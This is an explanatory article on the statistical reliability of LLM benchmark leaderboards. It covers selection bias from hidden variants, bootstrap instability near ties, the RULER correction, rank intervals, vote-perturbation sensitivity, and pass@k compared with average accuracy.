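Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't calculate the bias. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried with the lead still being statistically significant. For a single variant, a lead over a fixed rival is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. For the best of 27 independent variants, the lead must exceed 2.90 standard errors. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so Yang and Chen treat 27 of them as equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which lowers the threshold to between about 2.3 and 2.8.

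The size of the overstatement depends on the correlation between models' scores, which is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a large knowledge test, and GSM8K, a smaller set of mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the variants' results had a typical correlation of about 0.9. But the leaderboard score weights both benchmarks equally, and GSM8K contributed 91% of the score's variance with 9% of the questions. The correlation between the variants' leaderboard scores was 0.46, which by Biau's formula would make the overstatement more than twice as large as a correlation of 0.9 would. The leaderboard correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's subjects instead of its individual questions, so it also depends on what counts as a new test.

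Hidden variants are a secondary concern for most places on a leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 of them the lead was not significant even if the developer had tried only one variant.

### A biased result can be stable

Bias and instability are separate problems, so a stable result may still be wrong. Biau gives an example with 2,981 independent, unbiased estimates of a quantity, each with a standard error of 0.100. An analyst who always reports the highest estimate will be 0.354 too high on average, but the reported value has a standard deviation of only 0.033. If a second analyst repeats the search with new data, the two results will probably be close, even though the chance that they come from the same candidate is only 1 in 2,981.

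The search can also shift the result while leaving its variance almost unchanged. If the analyst chooses by a different score that has a correlation of only 0.1 with each estimate's error, Biau's formulas give an average overstatement of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.0996, compared with 0.100 for an estimate chosen in advance. Someone who checked only how much the results varied would see no sign of the search. Averaging many such studies would narrow the error bar but leave it centred on the wrong value.

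If every developer tries the same number of variants, with equally noisy scores and the same correlations, the bias raises all the published scores by the same average amount and favors no developer. It can change the ranking when some developers try more variants than others. Suppose developer A has 27 variants, each with a true score of 50, developer B has one model with a true score of 51, and all the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. A's highest-scoring variant would rank above B's model about 81% of the time.

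Correcting the bias still leaves models of nearly equal quality hard to rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found this using a correction based on resampling, which did reduce the inflation in scores.

### Choosing the highest estimate anyway

Someone who has to choose one option should often still take the one with the highest estimate. Gelman stresses that the curse is about expecting too much from decisions, not about making bad ones. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the evaluator has no other reason to prefer one option, the Bayesian adjustment keeps the options in the same order. In Smith and Winkler's example with Δ = 1, the chosen option has an average true value of 0.68, compared with 0 for a random choice, even though its estimate is 0.54 too high.

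A company in this position can adopt the top-ranked model and plan for a somewhat lower score. It should be more careful if the leader was tested on 50 prompts and the runner-up on 5,000, because the leader's score then needs a much larger adjustment than the runner-up's. Testing both models again on the same new prompts would give an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, if the company reports only the new scores.

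## How leaderboards change order when resampled

Most public leaderboards rank models by their average score over all tasks or by a rating fitted to all votes. They don't select one output from a set of candidates, so selected-output metrics can't be the reason their order changes under resampling. These changes show how unstable a ranking can be even with an ordinary mean. To find out whether a metric such as pass@k is less stable, researchers need to rank the same models on the same data with that metric and with a mean.

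### Why the ordinary bootstrap favours a lucky leader

The bootstrap resamples the observed tasks as if they were the whole population. This works well for the average score of one model but badly for ranking near-ties, because it also uses the observed gap between two models as the true gap.

If two models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of coming first on a fresh set of tasks. On the tasks at hand, one is ahead by luck. Resampling those tasks preserves that lead on average and adds new noise about as large as the noise that produced it. If the errors are normal, the observed leader comes first in 75% of resamples on average. This overstates its chance of winning a rerun on fresh tasks, which is still 50%.

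Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found the same weakness in simulations. Bootstrap intervals for a model's rank covered the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Their definition of a true rank is strict, so if three models tie for first, the interval for each must include all of the first three places.

One remedy is to draw fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains. Drawing m tasks instead of all N multiplies the noise in each resample by √(N/m). The observed gap between two models stays the same, so a lucky lead reverses in more of the resamples. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Sikun Xu and colleagues apply this method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, to whole leaderboards. Their default m is N^0.9, or 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.

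The table shows how well this works for two equally good models on 500 tasks, assuming normally distributed errors. The correct values would be 50% in the second column and 100% in the third.

| Tasks per resample | Average chance that the observed leader stays first | Share of the winner's inflation detected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 75% | 71% |
| 268 | 70% | 81% |
| 41 | 59% | 96% |

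The default therefore fixes only part of the problem. A simulation by Xu and colleagues agrees closely with this calculation. For two models half a point apart, the correction removed 82% of the inflation with 268 tasks per resample and 96% with 41.

Very small resamples, by contrast, hide real differences. When one simulated model was 10 points better than the other, it came first in 97% of resamples of 268 tasks but in only 81% of resamples of 41 tasks. The smaller resamples also led to an average correction of 0.82 points, although the winner's score was actually inflated by less than 0.01 points.

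There is no general rule for choosing the resample size m. In simulations with 2 to 100 models, the choice made little difference when the models were closely spaced, and large resamples worked best when the models were far apart. When 100 models were exactly equal, the default m gave errors about 50% larger than the best m did.

### Adjusted scores, rank intervals and tiers

Xu and colleagues combine their results in the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). They rank all the models on several thousand resamples of m tasks, using the same tasks for every model within each resample.

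The first result is an adjustment to the published scores. For the model in place k, it is

adjustment = √(m/N) × average over resamples of (score in the resample − score on all N tasks)

Both scores in the brackets belong to the model that ranked k-th in that resample. The square root scales the result down because a test with m tasks is noisier than one with N. If the winners of 268-task resamples score on average 1.2 points higher in the resample than on all 500 tasks, the adjustment for first place is 0.73 × 1.2 = 0.88 points. Subtracting this adjustment corrects for the optimizer's curse.

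A model's rank probabilities are the shares of the same resamples in which it takes each place. Its 80% rank interval leaves out roughly the best 10% and worst 10% of its ranks.

The procedure then uses the intervals to group models into tiers. Starting from the top of the leaderboard, it adds models to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one place. Intervals of 1–6, 2–13 and 5–21 share fifth and sixth place, so these models would be in one tier. A model with an interval of 7–20 would start the next tier, even though its interval overlaps with two of the three.

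#### SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks. Each entry combines a language model with the agent software that runs it. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 396 tasks solved (79.2%). The third-place entry solved 394.

The two tied leaders ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third entry ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders had an 80% interval for rank that ran from first to sixth place. The adjustment lowered the leaders' tied score by 0.9 points to 78.3%.

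Thirteen entries shared the top tier, and all of their intervals included sixth place. The tier grows with wider intervals, to 15 entries at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%.

The rank probabilities come from resamples of 268 tasks, so they only approximate the chances of winning a new test of 500 tasks. An entry that is really better than its rivals would win the larger test more often than estimated here.

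The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, with a median gain of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, though this comparison is rough because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too.

#### Other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues analysed 14 benchmarks and found more than one model in the top tier on 12 of them. The adjustment to the top score exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The table shows six of the 14.

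| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

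The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest adjustments. But a benchmark doesn't need many tasks if one model is far enough ahead, as the telecom results show.

#### Checking the adjustment on held-out tasks

To test the adjustment, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the gap between the first-place score and the held-out score from 2.38 points to 0.73. For second to fifth place, it cut the error roughly in half. These errors are about 1.4 times as large as they would be on the full benchmarks, because each ranking used only half of the tasks.

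The adjustment is much less accurate for a single leaderboard than it is on average. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical (root-mean-square) error in one winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The adjustment corrects for the average winner's luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than that.

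The proof behind RULER assumes that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal models within each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization. Real models probably differ by many small amounts, and when those differences are about as large as the noise, the correction can leave some inflation or remove too much. Two models in the same tier may therefore differ in quality, even though the benchmark has too few tasks to show which is better.

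RULER also measures only the noise from the choice of tasks. Generating new answers or rerunning a judge would add more noise, and hidden variants or leaked test questions could bias the scores in ways that resampling can't detect.

### The choice of what to resample

Because a bootstrap over tasks can't add subjects that the benchmark lacks, a ranking may be much less certain than it suggests.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows this with the knowledge test MMLU. The study used the results of 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and each question asked in 100 prompt wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

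They build rank intervals from significance tests instead of resampling. For each pair of models, they test whether one is better than the other, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In the earlier simulations, intervals of this kind covered the true rank 98% of the time, even when models were tied.

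| Treated as the sample | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 570,000 | Every model has only one possible place |
| Prompt wordings | 100 | Almost the same as for individual answers |
| Subjects | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

All three analyses use the same average scores, so they rank the models in the same order. They differ in how much the gap between two models varies from one unit to the next. Using only 57 of the prompt wordings did not change the result, so the wider intervals for subjects come from variation between subjects rather than from the smaller sample.

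The first analysis is misleading for most purposes because it treats 100 answers to the same question as independent evidence, and its conclusions apply only to this set of questions. Someone choosing a model for a new subject needs the third analysis.

Individual subjects also differ in how well they separate the models. One model was clearly the best on clinical knowledge, but the virology test could hardly distinguish any of them.

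*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also predicts a model's rank on an untested task. The method first finds a rank interval for every existing task, then takes a range that covers most of these intervals. This range can be wide because the model's rank on each task is uncertain or because its rank varies between tasks. On TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, two of the top models, CAT and RealMLP, had identical predicted ranges. CAT's rank was uncertain on most of the 51 datasets, while RealMLP's was well established on some datasets but differed between them. More data per dataset would narrow the range for CAT more than for RealMLP.

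Agreement with a full benchmark can make a shorter one look more reliable than it is. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) reduced 15 benchmarks to about 35% of their questions. In mathematics, the ranking on the selected questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, but rankings from 100 random samples of questions had an average correlation of only 0.76 with each other. For benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.58. A correlation of 0.58 means that two samples disagree about the order of roughly one pair of models in five. The correlation with the full benchmark is higher partly because the full benchmark includes the selected questions, so some of the same chance variation affects both rankings.

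### Changing a handful of votes

Resampling shows how random changes to the data would affect the ranking. Another approach is to look for the smallest change that would alter it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) did this in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* for leaderboards based on votes between two responses. These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one entrant beats the other.

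The researchers estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first, and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, removing five votes was enough to change the top model, as was reversing the outcome of three.

These numbers mostly reflect a near-tie for first place. Models in this dataset averaged about 1,800 comparisons each, so chance alone typically changes a model's number of wins by about 20. A lead that three reversed votes can overturn is well within that range, and an ordinary error bar would show that it is not secure.

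Other leads were much harder to overturn. Changing the winner in MT-Bench's human votes required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by more than the error bars. This took 13 times as many changes on average.

Changing up to 30 randomly chosen votes hardly affected the overall order, so the ranking's sensitivity to a few well-chosen votes has little bearing on ordinary sampling noise. It matters more for manipulation, because a person who can cast or block those votes could decide which of two close models comes first. Removing a whole model, as happens when a company retires one, could also rearrange many of the others.

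### Two audits from September 2026

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits a ranking from Sarkar's own research. That research asked eight language models to identify the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated each request several times, and ranked the models by how consistent their answers were. The ranking therefore measured reproducibility, not accuracy.

A bootstrap over the prompts showed how often each model kept its exact place.

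| Place | Prompts tested | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 68% |
| Second | 22 | 68% |
| Third | 19 | 48% |
| Fourth | 19 | 27% |
| Fifth | 20 | 47% |
| Sixth | 6 | 48% |
| Seventh | 20 | 86% |
| Eighth | 18 | 99% |

The last two models were clearly less consistent than the others, whose order was uncertain. Middle places are less stable partly because a model there can move up or down, while a model at either end can move in only one direction. Requiring a model to keep its exact place is also a strict test, as the MS MARCO bootstrap showed even with thousands of queries.

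Some of the uncertainty came from choices in the analysis. Sarkar had tested some prompts more than once and needed a rule for which results to keep. Two reasonable rules gave different scores for four of the eight models and changed the ranks of three. With only eight models and about 20 prompts, the study is too small to show how common such problems are elsewhere.

The second audit found changes in rank too large for the choice of questions to explain. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran each benchmark with its original software, then again with a standard set of rules for prompts, text generation and scoring, keeping the questions and correct answers the same.

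Some of the original scores came from obvious faults. One benchmark stopped output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the benchmark cut it off before it gave any answers. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the calculation. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, but both were correct, so it scored 100%.

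Under the standard rules, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on six benchmarks. It was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions.

Berriche and colleagues then drew 5,000 bootstrap samples of the questions. Every move of three or more places went in the same direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. A different selection of questions would therefore have been very unlikely to reverse these moves.

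A bootstrap of the original results could not have revealed the faults. A model that loses all its answers to a line break loses them in every resample, so its low rank would look stable. The audit shows that the old ranking depended heavily on technical details, but the new ranking is not necessarily the true one. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their rules are the only correct ones, and some of their choices, such as whether to give partial credit, are open to debate.

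Smaller changes can also reorder a leaderboard. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed the scoring method of multiple-choice tests, the order of the answer choices, and the symbols that label them. Several of these changes lowered the Kendall correlation with the original ranking of 11 models to 0.75 or less. In the most detailed example it fell to 0.56, which means 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

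### Pass@k compared with average accuracy

The reshuffling described so far happened with averages and ratings that use all the data. *Don't Pass@k* compares such an average with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The experiment ranked 11 language models on four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, and every model answered every question 80 times.

The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate of accuracy. In its simplest form, a model that answers a question correctly in c of n attempts scores (c + 1)/(n + 2) on that question. This score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the experiment effectively compares pass@k with the average. The Bayesian version also gives an uncertainty estimate that works even with few attempts.

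The reference ranking was based on the average over all 80 attempts. The researchers counted how many attempts per question each method needed before its ranking matched the reference exactly and stayed that way.

| Competition | Average accuracy | Best pass@k score |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |

The average therefore needed roughly 40% fewer attempts. On AIME 2025, even the average did not settle reliably within 80 attempts.

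This comparison favours the average, because the average also defines the correct ranking. Pass@k measures something else, and it might rank the models differently even with unlimited attempts. A fairer test would compare each metric's ranking with the one that metric would give with unlimited attempts.

A simulation in the same paper avoids most of this problem. It used 11 imaginary models with known success rates, and all the metrics eventually produced the same ranking. Pass@k still took longer to do so, so for these models it really was noisier.

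#### Why pass@k can be noisier or steadier

Pass@k gives more weight to hard questions than the average success rate does. If a model's success rate on a question is p, a small improvement in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as it raises the average. For pass@8, this factor is almost four on a question that the model solves 10% of the time and almost zero on one that it solves 90% of the time.

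Whether this helps depends on where the models differ. The table shows how many attempts each metric needs to detect a small improvement, relative to average accuracy. The calculation assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the questions are fixed, and the number of attempts is much larger than k. In the last column, the improvement on each question is proportional to the square of that question's failure rate, so it is largest on the hardest questions.

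| Metric | Same improvement on every question | Improvement mostly on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@2 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| Pass@4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Pass@8 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Pass@k needs 20% to 41% more attempts than the average when one model is slightly better on everything, but far fewer when the better model differs mainly on hard questions. MRR and NDCG showed a similar trade-off, as each was better at detecting a different kind of improvement.

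In the real experiment, the best pass@k score needed 57% more attempts than the average on HMMT and 79% more on BrUMO. Noise like that in the table probably explains part of these extra attempts, and the choice of reference ranking may explain some of the rest.

#### Twenty models and 72 ranking methods

A larger study supports the idea that the two metrics have slightly different targets. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same four competitions with 20 models and again collected 80 answers to each question. It compared 72 ways of turning the answers into a ranking, including averages, pass@k, voting rules and the Bradley–Terry model.

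With all 80 answers, most methods ranked the models in nearly the same order as average accuracy did. Their Kendall correlation with that ranking averaged 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the competition, and 19 to 34 methods matched it exactly. Pass@2 had a correlation of 0.937 on HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions, so it reversed about six of the 190 pairs of models. Sampling different answers can't explain these reversals, because both rankings used the same set.

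With one answer per question, plain accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking on HMMT, so about 20 of the 190 model pairs were in the wrong order. Pooling all 120 questions raised the correlation to 0.865, which left about 13 pairs in the wrong order. The study could not include pass@k in this test because pass@k needs at least two answers to differ from accuracy.

In the same test, Nanson's rule, a voting method that eliminates weak candidates in rounds, had the highest correlation with its own full ranking on the pooled questions, at 0.89. Its correlation with the ranking by average accuracy was 0.81, lower than that of plain accuracy.

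#### Adding a greedy answer

Hariri and colleagues tried to make rankings based on few answers more stable by adding one greedy answer per question. A model produces a greedy answer by always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment instead of sampling at random. The Bayesian method counts this answer as prior evidence.

| Competition | Change in correlation with the full ranking | Reduction in its spread | Correlation between greedy and sampled rankings |
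|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | +0.049 | 52% | 0.77 |
| AIME 2024 | +0.020 | 42% | 0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.008 | 17% | 0.66 |
| HMMT 2025 | −0.022 | 16% | 0.64 |

With only one sampled answer per question, the greedy answer makes up half of the evidence and is the same every time, so the rankings vary less. They become more accurate only if ranking the models by greedy answers gives much the same order as ranking them by sampled answers. The benefit was largest on BrUMO, where the two rankings were most similar, but on HMMT the greedy answers made the ranking worse. Four competitions are too few to establish this pattern firmly.

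On the pooled questions, using the greedy answers as a prior lowered the correlation from 0.865 to 0.786. The prior probably did more harm with more questions because random errors average out over 120 questions, while a consistent difference between greedy and sampled answers does not. Hariri and colleagues recommend checking on a small pilot sample that the two kinds of answers rank the models similarly, and using the plain average if they don't.
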